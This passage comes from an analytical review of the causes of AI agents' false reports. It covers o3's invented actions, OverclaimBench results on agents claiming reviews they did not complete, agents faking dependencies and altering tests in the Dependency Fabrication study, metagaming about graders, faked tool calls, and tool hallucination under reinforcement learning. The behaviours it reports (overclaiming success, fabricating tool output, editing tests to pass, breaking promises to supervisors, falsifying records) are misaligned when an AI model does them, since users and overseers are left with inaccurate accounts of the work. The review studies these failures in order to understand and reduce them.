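| Weaker | 11 | 12 | 1 | 26 |
| None | 3 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| None, answer in two parts | 8 | 22 | 2 | 28 |
| Total | 60 of 151 | 61 of 151 | 3 of 150 | 123 of 150 |

By these counts, o1-preview made a false claim in 40% of runs and o1 in 82%. (The accompanying text gives 6.7% and 27%, which do not match the table.) The difference between the models is mostly because o1 was less likely to disclose that it had taken a shortcut.

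The comparison between o1-preview and o1 is weaker evidence about the effect of the reward. According to Halstead and Westover, OpenAI left the reinforcement-learning stage of deliberative alignment out of o1-preview's training. Even if they are right, o1-preview still had other reinforcement learning, because OpenAI has said that it used the method to train the whole o-series to reason. Halstead and Westover acknowledge that o1 may also have had more capabilities training than o1-preview.

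Under the proposed mechanism, a model should lie more when it is confident that the full procedure would have given the same answer. o3-mini did lie more when a comment in the code said that the number was prime. But the weaker-hint prompt and the first no-hint prompt differ only in that comment, and removing it slightly increased false claims, from 12 to 15 for o1-preview and from 26 to 30 for o1.

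In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt called the wider pattern "apparent-success-seeking" in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He was describing his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts and then declared the task finished, often with a long list of what it had done and a row of checkmarks. When he asked it to reproduce a published study, it left out substantial parts without saying so. Opus 4.6 was better but still did this.

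Greenblatt attributes the behaviour mainly to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. The parts the models skipped tended to be tricky ones whose completion was hard to verify, so he guesses that training rewarded skipping parts where a failure would be obvious. He also noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Training may have penalised long answers or cut them off, which would explain why a model stops early but not why it conceals this.

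He thinks the behaviour is better explained by a mix of habits that scored well in training than by a single goal. He is unsure how much of it would remain if developers fixed the grading of their existing tasks. When he asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it usually answered immediately that it hadn't. His evidence is one expert's experience with unusually hard tasks, so it suggests where to look for a cause but doesn't establish one.

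### What agents claim to have read

Smyth and colleagues tested this impression with OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks. In one, an agent checks 240 files of mathematical proofs. In others, it audits the security of a billing service or decides whether a payments program is ready for release. Nothing is broken or missing, and each task's files fit within the context of every proprietary model tested. The prompts don't pressure the agent to lie, and they ask it to explain how it scoped its review.

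The team ran twelve models, each 20 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched each agent's record for lines that appeared in only one file, and counted a file as read if even one such line had reached the agent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report with the list of files the agent had and had not opened.

Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent gave a misleading report, either explicitly claiming a complete review or not mentioning the unread files. The table groups the incomplete runs by model family.

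| Models | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 (3 models) | 189 of 300 | 65.1% | 7.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 (3 models) | 219 of 300 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 93.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Open-weight models (4) | 244 of 400 | 61.5% | 13.5% | 75.0% |

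The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that defects might remain.

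Agents were about as likely to falsely claim a complete review when they had covered less than a tenth of the text as when they had covered nearly all of it. This is what one would expect if agents habitually ended reports with that claim, regardless of the work they had done. Either version of the reward hypothesis could explain the habit, but so could imitation of human reports, written by people who usually had done the work.

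A further experiment separated doing the work from reporting it by requiring six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are copies of a model that the main agent directs. The same models left 342 of 600 runs incomplete when working alone and 195 of 600 when delegating. However, the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Fewer users would receive a misleading report overall, but delegation did not make the agents more honest about the work they had left undone.

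Some of those false reports may have had a more ordinary cause, with the main agent repeating a subagent's false report instead of inventing one. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

Another finding suggests a cause other than reward. The team gave a model a single faulty proof to check. In runs where the model approved the proof, it often restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected. If so, it could have made the false claim without registering that it had skipped the check, even if no grader had ever rewarded such a claim.

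Smyth and colleagues state that testing whether reward causes overclaiming was beyond the scope of their work. They made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. This fits goal misgeneralisation, which predicts honest reports on easy work, but almost any explanation predicts the same because an agent that always finishes has nothing to overclaim.

### OpenAI's explanation of o3

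OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, according to Smyth and colleagues' account of the August 2025 GPT-5 system card. This is the specification-gaming explanation. It deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because only OpenAI could inspect o3's graders, but it is a diagnosis and not a published experiment comparing two rewards.

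OpenAI's remedy was to train the model on impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. In the example of eight attempts above, this both adds the missing failures and raises the reward for admitting them. If the remedy works, that would not show which of the two changes was needed.

Results from outside OpenAI suggest that the remedy worked in some situations but not others. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests in which agents face obstacles such as a file that will not download. GPT-5 did much better than other agents on two of the tasks, which the paper attributes to OpenAI's training against deception. On the first task, however, its deception rate was 62.5%, compared with 27.5% for the older GPT-4.1. When GPT-5 could not download a file, it still often wrote a substitute, but it consistently stated that the contents were synthetic. Rewarding admissions could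 produce this behavior, since it trains the model to disclose a substitution but not to avoid making one.

The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after this change in training, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, the highest share of any family. This does not show that the training failed, because nobody has published OverclaimBench results for o3, and the earlier rate could have been even higher. The tasks also differ, and a model that has learned to report that a task is impossible has not necessarily learned to report that it skipped files it could have read.

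OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats the deception evaluations from the GPT-5 card and adds two behaviours found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which is using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. According to Smyth and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic, and Anthropic's Claude 5 cards score models on "false completion claims". These documents confirm that overclaiming continued after the 2025 remedy, but a finished model's score does not identify the reward behind the behaviour.

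The scaffold also affects the behaviour. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents software that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain, so they could pass the tests only by faking the package or altering the tests. In a system called SetupX, Qwen3.5 Plus did so in all 16 runs when the prompt had no rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs when it had one. In another case, the agent invented a secret key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected value in the test to match.

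SetupX and a second system, Repo2Run, marked most of the faked setups as successful, even though SetupX has separate agents that look for faults. Using either system's verdict as a reward would train models to fabricate. This makes OpenAI's account of o3 more plausible, because it shows how easily even a carefully designed grader can accept work that only appears successful.

Matter also built a simpler scaffold with a direct rule against faking packages and a clear way to stop and report the problem. With it, neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in any of 16 runs. Luna has the highest misleading rate on OverclaimBench, at 96.2% of incomplete runs, so the behaviour depends heavily on context, whatever the model learned in training. In Repo2Run, the same two measures worked only with a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests. One reading is that the models pursue whatever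 the scaffold appears to count as success, which can include an honest report of failure if the scaffold provides for one.

### Reasoning about the grader

If training rewards apparent success, a sufficiently capable model might learn to think about what its grader will reward. OpenAI looked for this in saved copies of a model from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It published the results in March 2026 as *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the situation described in the prompt. In one reasoning trace, the model considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for a requirement.

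Metagaming became more common during training, on both safety tests and hard engineering tasks. On the safety tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend.

In many of the safety tests, misbehaviour rose or stayed at a similarly high rate. In one, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its earlier survey answers, it fluctuated but showed no significant net change. OpenAI also found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments in this period. This seems to conflict with the claim that o3's graders rewarded attempts that only looked successful. Both can be true if the graders made their mistakes in another part of the training, or if OpenAI's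 monitoring did not count a persuasive but false report as a hack.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader drive its behaviour. They gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model behaved, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

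In the test, the agent has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its coding task. The table shows how often an early and a late checkpoint from o3's training broke this promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

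For most of their comparisons, the team expresses such differences in log-odds, which allows for the fact that rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is how often the model takes an action when it believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ is how often it takes the action when it believes the reverse. A $\Delta$ of zero means the grader has no more influence than the other party. For the broken promises, $\Delta$ is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the agent could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

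Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the grader's influence over the model grew relative to that of users, leadership and EU law, which the team included as a control. The influence of those other parties relative to each other changed much less, so it is unlikely that the grader's influence grew just because later checkpoints learned the documents better.

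During training, o3's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that reasoning about rewards became more common. This does not mean that reinforcement learning made o3 break more promises. The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. The early checkpoint started well above both of its figures in the table, and both sets of documents lowered its rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

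All the o3 evidence comes from a single training run, with no comparison run that used a different reward. Højmark and colleagues also examined two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a reward for passing unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This links the increases to a stage of outcome-based training, but only a copy trained with tamper-proof tests could show whether the cheating contributed or whether any reward for passing tests would have had the same effect.

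Other models show signs of the same thing. According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

A model that adjusts its reports to what it believes about its grader should stop overclaiming once it believes that graders compare reports with the record, while a model that has only picked up the habits Greenblatt describes should continue. Researchers could test this on OverclaimBench with Højmark and colleagues' method, by training two copies of an agent on documents that differ only in how they describe graders checking reports.

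### Does cheating on tests spread to false reports?

Rewarded cheating might also change a model more broadly. Smyth and colleagues' summary of *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) says that a model that learned reward hacking on real coding tasks became broadly misaligned. Standard safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment in chat-like tests but not when the model worked as an agent. Overclaims by coding agents could survive safety training in the same way, even if a developer sees none in ordinary conversation.

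This route probably does not explain o3's false reports. When OpenAI ran some of the same tests on checkpoints from o3's training, it found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning, and successful reward hacking had been rare anyway. Later training also changed o3's behaviour as an agent in at least one test, where the rate of falsifying records fell from 95.2% at the last of those checkpoints to 0.7% in the released model.

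Reasoning about graders in that test also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%, but OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. In a test where an agent under pressure may falsely claim to have completed an impossible coding task, such reasoning barely declined, from 62.1% to 58.3%. These figures measure only the reasoning, so they do not show how well OpenAI's training removed the false claims.

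### Rewarding the report separately

The most direct remedy for specification gaming is a grader that reads the full record of the agent's actions. This only works if the record is trustworthy, because a grader that relies on a forged record will reward faked actions as readily as a false summary. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and some experimented with tampering. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

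OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model had to follow and whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the score for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

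One of OpenAI's examples is a small false report of finished work. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not easily guarantee the counts, then put a number in brackets after each sentence as if it had counted. One sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words. The model wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

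The model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher.

The most informative experiment used a weak model to grade both the answer and the confession. As training went on, the weak grader rated the main answers as more accurate, while a stronger evaluator rated them as less accurate. This controlled experiment on a version of a commercial model shows that rewarding apparent success can produce it at the expense of real success. Yet the confessions became more honest under an equally weak grader, until the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

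A grader's inability to check everything is therefore not enough to make a model lie. OpenAI argues that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to write than a consistent false one that satisfies the judge. When an admission carries no penalty, honesty is the easier way to earn the reward, whereas an admission in the main answer may reduce the model's reward. This may also be why Greenblatt's agents admitted what they had done when he asked them afterwards, while o1 nearly always denied taking shortcuts when the question was part of the task.

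Confessions do not correct the misleading answer, and OpenAI tested them only on a small scale. Most of the violations they missed occurred when the model was confused or had not noticed its mistake. A confession would not reveal the error if an agent silently corrected a faulty proof while reading it and sincerely reported that every step was sound.

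## Does training with tools cause fabrication when the tools are absent?

One cause Transluce suggested for o3's false claims is that the model was trained with real tools and continued to act as if it had them when it didn't. This could happen even if the grader rewarded only true claims in training, because the same claims would be false without the tools.

### How a true sentence becomes a false one

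Suppose a developer trains a model in a scaffold with a working code interpreter. When the model writes a call to the interpreter, the scaffold pauses the model, runs the code and inserts the output before the model continues. If the final answer is correct, the reward reinforces both the call and the true report that the code ran. The developer then releases the model in a chat window with no interpreter. The model still writes the call, but nothing pauses it or runs the code. The most likely text after a call is an output, so the model writes one itself.

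Even when a tool is available, the software connecting it to the model can be partly responsible for an invented result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 faulty runs in which commercial models had made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. The scaffold gave priority to the final answer, so the run ended before the action was carried out, and the answer gave the result the model expected. The interface also affected how often Qwen2.5-14B called its tools, which it did in 61% of runs in this scaffold and 93.5% with its native function calling.

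Training with working tools could contribute to fabrication in two ways. First, the model may learn to call tools and report their results, then keep doing so out of habit when the tools are absent. If this is the cause, fabrication should increase during training with tools, mainly for tools similar to those used in training, and should not increase during training without tools.

The other explanation is that the model hasn't learned to check whether a tool is available. If every training task comes with the tools it needs, the model is never rewarded for noticing that one is absent. It should then also fail when an unfamiliar tool is absent, and perhaps when something else is missing, such as an image. Adding some training tasks without the tool should reduce these failures.

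Checking can also disappear if it has a cost. Suppose a share $m$ of training tasks lack the tool, that checking raises the average reward by $g$ on those tasks, and that it lowers the average reward by $c$ on the others, perhaps because the model sometimes wrongly decides that a tool is missing. On average, training favours checking when

$$m\,g > (1-m)\,c$$

With $g = 0.5$ and $c = 0.02$, about 4% of tasks would have to lack the tool. If none do, training makes checking less common whenever checking reduces reward, even slightly. If checking doesn't reduce reward in that case, training has no average effect on it, and a model that already checked should continue.

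### A benchmark of missing tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models act as if they have a tool they were not given. Its benchmark covers 296 tools, with two questions for each. In the no-tool task, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the system prompt contains only "You are a helpful assistant." In the irrelevant-tool task, the user asks for something, such as a weather report, that requires a particular tool, but the model has only an unrelated one, such as a calculator. The team removed questions that a model could partly answer from memory.

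DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies, and it agreed with people on the vast majority of those the team checked by hand. It counted a reply as a hallucination if the model claimed or used a missing tool, tried to create one, or simply answered the question. The measure includes invented answers that never mention a tool. A model could pass by saying that the tool was unavailable or by explaining how the user might use it.

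The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already failed 34.8% of the no-tool prompts. When a user told it to look up a restaurant with a named tool, it wrote that it had used the tool and found the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues then trained this model using ReCall, a method that applies GRPO to tool use and rewards only the outcome. The training tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic dataset in which each question comes with the tools needed to answer it. The model had to reason before calling a tool, and a tool runner returned real results. They tested a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Hallucination rates on both tasks rose substantially as the reward on new SynTool problems increased.

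They also trained a copy to call tools without reasoning first, using the same data, reward and settings. The table gives the results, along with two attempted remedies.

| Version of the model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool training without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool training with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
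| With reasoning, then a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, then preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The rise from 34.8% to 90.2% would be expected if the model kept a habit from training with tools. It could also have happened because the model doesn't check whether tools are available, if checking lowered the reward during training. But no copy of the model was trained with tools that were only sometimes available, so the experiment can't show that the constant presence of tools caused the increase.

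The irrelevant-tool results are harder to interpret because the system prompt told the model it needed to "conduct function calling" to get information "if needed", and this instruction may have led a model to call the wrong tool. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed 99.7% of these prompts without any reasoning training.

Yin and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning in general. They may be right, but the copy without reasoning also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the copy with reasoning. If hallucination rose in proportion to reward, a gain of 0.23 would add about 25 points on the no-tool task, but the observed increase was 55. Reasoning therefore seems to have had an effect of its own, although a fairer test would compare the two copies at the same reward, using an earlier checkpoint of the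 copy with reasoning. The increase from 34.8% to 41.4% for the copy without reasoning is about 20 more replies out of 296 and could be partly chance.

### Training on mathematics alone

To test whether practice with tools was the cause, the team trained the same starting model without tools, using GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Hallucination again rose on both benchmark tasks. The paper gives these rates only as curves, so the increase is harder to compare with the one from tool training.

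This counts against tool mismatch as the whole explanation. Training on mathematics problems cannot teach a model to call a tool and report its output, so it created no new habit that could persist. It also involved no tool that was later missing. Something else must have contributed to the increase in fabrication, even if tool training added to it.

A broader gap in what the reward checks could still explain the result. Every GSM8K problem supplies the facts needed to solve it, so training never rewards the model for recognizing that something is missing. Shi and colleagues' standard mathematics training had the same incentive, and after it Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is also the model used here, abstained less on problems that lacked necessary information. A model that has become more likely to answer any question will also be more likely to answer when it has no tool, and the judge counts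 a direct answer as a hallucination.

The leftover-habit explanation could also hold if Qwen's developer had already trained the starting model on tool use and mathematics training then brought out that habit. Testing this would require a starting model with no tool training.

### Did the model just stop saying no?

The rise in hallucination probably did not come from a general loss of ability. Yin and colleagues found that, after training with tools, the model's score fell from 62.4% to 59.8% on IFEval, a test of following basic instructions, and from 60.8% to 59.4% on ComplexBench, which uses more complex ones. Its score on a separate test of tool calls over several turns rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

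These tests do not rule out a general loss of abstention, because a model that never abstains can still do well on a test whose instructions it can follow. The relevant test would use unanswerable questions unrelated to tools, such as those in *AbstentionBench*. If the model also stopped abstaining on those, fabricating when tools are missing would be only one example of a wider problem. The instruction tests also covered only the tool-trained model, not the one trained on mathematics, for which this question matters most.

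Finished reasoning models also hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts on no-tool prompts, but the difference was much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 17.6% of these prompts and DeepSeek-V3 on 10.8%. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 hallucinated on 4.4% and the ordinary version on 1.0%. The 90.2% from the 7-billion-parameter experiment is therefore far from typical, even among reasoning models.

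Some of the increase may not come from reinforcement learning. A Qwen model trained to imitate R1's reasoning hallucinated on 74.3% of no-tool prompts, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary Qwen model. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, which leaves its parameters unchanged, raised the no-tool rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more replies out of 296. On the irrelevant-tool task, it raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. Training may have shaped how Qwen3 behaves in its reasoning mode, so this comparison doesn't rule out the reward as a cause, but it does show that switching on reasoning can raise the hallucination rate without further training.

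### Changes inside the model

The team also looked for internal changes that might explain why mathematics training affected tool use. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two versions of a model represent the same inputs. For each layer, it makes a table of how similar the internal states are for every pair of inputs. If $K$ is the table before training and $L$ the table after it, then

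$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC is a statistical measure of how strongly the tables are related. A CKA of 1 means that the representations match, and 0 means that they are completely dissimilar.

After mathematics training, CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics questions but fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers for tool questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the training improved mathematical reasoning while damaging the parts of the model that handle tool requests.

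An appendix to the same paper makes this explanation less convincing. In the tool-trained model, early-layer CKA fell only to about 0.86–0.88, with similar results for tool and mathematics questions, yet the model hallucinated on 90.2% of no-tool prompts. If internal drift caused the fabrication, it should have been large here. The two analyses used different tool questions, so their values are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to treat drift as the cause.

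The team also trained a linear probe on activations from different parts of a trained model to distinguish honest from hallucinated replies. Its accuracy peaked in the later layers at a little over 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did only slightly better than guessing on the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward components. This suggests that the differences build up gradually across layers, but does not show what produces them. The team acknowledges that the paper does not give a complete causal account.

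### Warnings and preference training

Telling the tool-trained model not to use tools it had not been given reduced its hallucination rate on the no-tool task only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, worked much better. When a tool was missing, the preferred response acknowledged this and the rejected one invented a tool and its output. To discourage needless refusals, other pairs covered cases where the tool was available, with a correct call as the preferred response and a refusal as the rejected one. Hallucination fell to 55.8% on the no-tool task, still well above the 34.8% before tool training. The SynTool reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34, so the model lost about half of its gain from tool training.

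Yin and colleagues say that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but one attempt at preference training cannot establish this. They applied the preference training, DPO, after tool training, when hallucination was already common. Including tasks without tools during the original training might have prevented the increase with less loss of utility. They did not try this, and they list new reward designs among the unexplored remedies.

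### Developers' tests with disabled tools and missing images

OpenAI included such cases in training GPT-5. As part of a wider effort to reward the model for admitting failure, it disabled tools or made them return errors, and removed important content from some users' requests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the resulting reasoning model with o3, and the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives later results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the browsing test, the tool does not work, and in the image test, OpenAI removed all the pictures from questions about charts. The table gives the rates of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

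| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Coding with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The improvements from o3 to GPT-5 fit the missing-check explanation, because the test cases closely resemble the new training cases. However, o3 and GPT-5 are different models, and OpenAI did not report results for a copy of GPT-5 trained without these cases. On *AbstentionBench*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained rose only from 44% with o3 to 53% with GPT-5. If the training had taught a general habit of noticing missing information, the gain would probably have been larger.

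The browsing result for o3 also shows that noticing a broken tool may not be enough to prevent deception. The GPT-5.2 card describes a test in which every call to the browsing tool returns an error, so the model does not have to check whether the tool works. o3 was deceptive 61% of the time, and if it received the same errors, it was deceptive despite seeing them. A reward for producing an answer regardless would explain this better than a failure to check the tool alone.

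GPT-5.2's results suggest that models learn to handle broken tools and missing images separately. Its deception rate was almost the same as GPT-5.1's with a broken browser, but much higher with missing images. OpenAI found that strict instructions, such as to output only an integer, explained part of the increase because GPT-5.2 prioritized the required format over abstaining. But the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% when the format was lenient. A change in training may have weakened how the model handles missing images without affecting browsing, but OpenAI does not identify one.

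The coding result is less worrying than it looks, because on some tasks that did not match the supplied code, GPT-5.2 tried to build the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI called this unintended but arguably in good faith, since the model was not claiming success without trying.

Anthropic's test is closer to the original hypothesis because the tool is absent, not broken. In 500 prompts, a user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database without the necessary tool connected. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and results. Mythos Preview consistently said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's results, Mythos Preview avoided hallucination on 84.8% of these prompts, compared with 35.1%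 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 exaggerates the improvement because Anthropic chose prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. Opus 4.5 may also have been at a disadvantage if it shared those weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a still higher score when tools were missing, though Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview when the prompt referred to something else that was missing, such as an attachment. The card states that Anthropic trains Claude not to claim capabilities it lacks, but does not compare models with and without that training.

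### Varying the tools during training

The experiments closest to a direct test vary models' access to tools or the tools' reliability, but they don't measure fabrication. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) compares models trained with and without a tool for cropping and enlarging images. After reinforcement learning without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL's tool calls barely helped or hurt accuracy, whereas outcome-based training with the tool preserved some of their benefit. Qwen3-VL, which had learned to use the tool in earlier training, behaved similarly under all versions of the training, so earlier habits can evidently matter more than whether the latest stage includes the tool.

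If mathematics training made tool calls less important in the GSM8K experiment, as training did for Qwen2.5-VL, the higher hallucination rate might have come mostly from direct answers instead of imaginary calls. The benchmark counts both in one overall rate, which can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

Outcome reward may also teach models to call tools without using what they return. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found that in existing models, many visual tool calls returned evidence that the model then failed to use. It suggests that outcome-only reinforcement learning is a plausible common cause, but does not test this by changing the reward. If the answer doesn't depend on the tool's output, a model can skip the real call and still answer correctly, and the reward doesn't distinguish a real result from an invented one.

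Making tools fail during training does not necessarily encourage honesty. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests models on temporary errors, where the right response is to try again. Without training on faults, a model failed 808 times, and in 380 of those failures it made no second call, often saying that the tool seemed to have failed. After training with randomly introduced faults, total failures fell to 702, and those without a second call fell to about 240. The model's added persistence is useful when an error is temporary. But if the same reward applied when a tool was permanently missing, it could discourage the model from admitting that the tool is unavailable, which the user needs to know.

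None of these experiments varies whether tools are present during training and then counts fabrications when they are absent. A direct test could train four copies of one model for the same number of steps, three of them on the same tool-use questions. The first copy would always have the necessary tools. The second would lack them on a tenth of the questions and be rewarded for saying so. The third would lack them on the same questions but be rewarded only for correct answers. The fourth would train on questions that require no tools, a tenth of which would omit necessary information, and be rewarded for noticing the omission.

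If the problem is that the model doesn't check whether its tools are available, the copy rewarded for reporting missing tools should improve far more than the others. If training has made the model less likely to abstain in general, the copy trained without tools should improve almost as much. If the fabrication is a leftover habit, it should be more common with the tools used in training than with unfamiliar ones. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have to count invented tool results, calls to missing tools and direct answers separately, and also test whether the model abstains on questions that no tool could answer.

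## Does deleting earlier reasoning make models invent explanations?

Some services delete the reasoning trace behind each answer before the model reads the user's next message. If the user then asks how the model reached its first answer, the model has to explain work it can no longer see. Transluce proposed this as one reason o3 invented accounts of what it had done.

### What the model can see

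Suppose a user asks whether 6,319 is prime. To settle this by division, the model would have to try the 22 primes up to 79. In its trace, it tries the 11 primes up to 31, finds no divisor and stops. It wrongly answers that 6,319 is prime (71 × 89 = 6,319). The user then asks how it checked. The table shows the information available to the model when it writes each answer, apart from any new reasoning.

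| Answer | If the service deletes earlier reasoning | If the service keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| First | First question, trace of 11 divisions | The same |
| Second | First question, first answer, second question | First question, trace of 11 divisions, first answer, second question |

The model can reason again before its second answer. It might repeat the division, find the factor 71 and correct itself, but new reasoning can't recover what the first trace contained. If the model instead describes how people normally check such a number, it will claim to have divided by every prime up to 79, which it didn't do.

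The deletion leaves no visible gap. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, says that on its older models the conversation is "processed as if the thinking blocks were never there". The user may know more about the first trace than the model does, because Anthropic can show users a summary of the reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it.

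### From missing information to a false account

Transluce argues that the model may be unable to give a true account of what it did, while other pressures push it towards a plausible one. The user's question assumes that there is a method to describe, and a model trained to be helpful will tend to supply one. If the model is playing a human assistant, it will also tend to answer as if it remembers what it did a minute ago, because a person usually would.

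Deleting earlier reasoning could also turn one false claim into several. If the first answer included the sentence "I ran a quick script to check", the conversation still contains that sentence but not the trace that would contradict it. A model that treats its earlier message as true will then describe the script. This could explain why o3 justified impossible claims when users objected, but not why it first made them, because the trace was still available then.

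Even after its earlier reasoning is deleted, a model may still have evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example of a conversation with the reasoning removed, the tool calls and their results remain. If the model had run a program through such a tool, the call would normally still be in the conversation, so its absence is some evidence that the model ran nothing. Missing reasoning therefore better explains why a model misdescribes a calculation than why it invents a laptop.

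### How deletion could become a training cause

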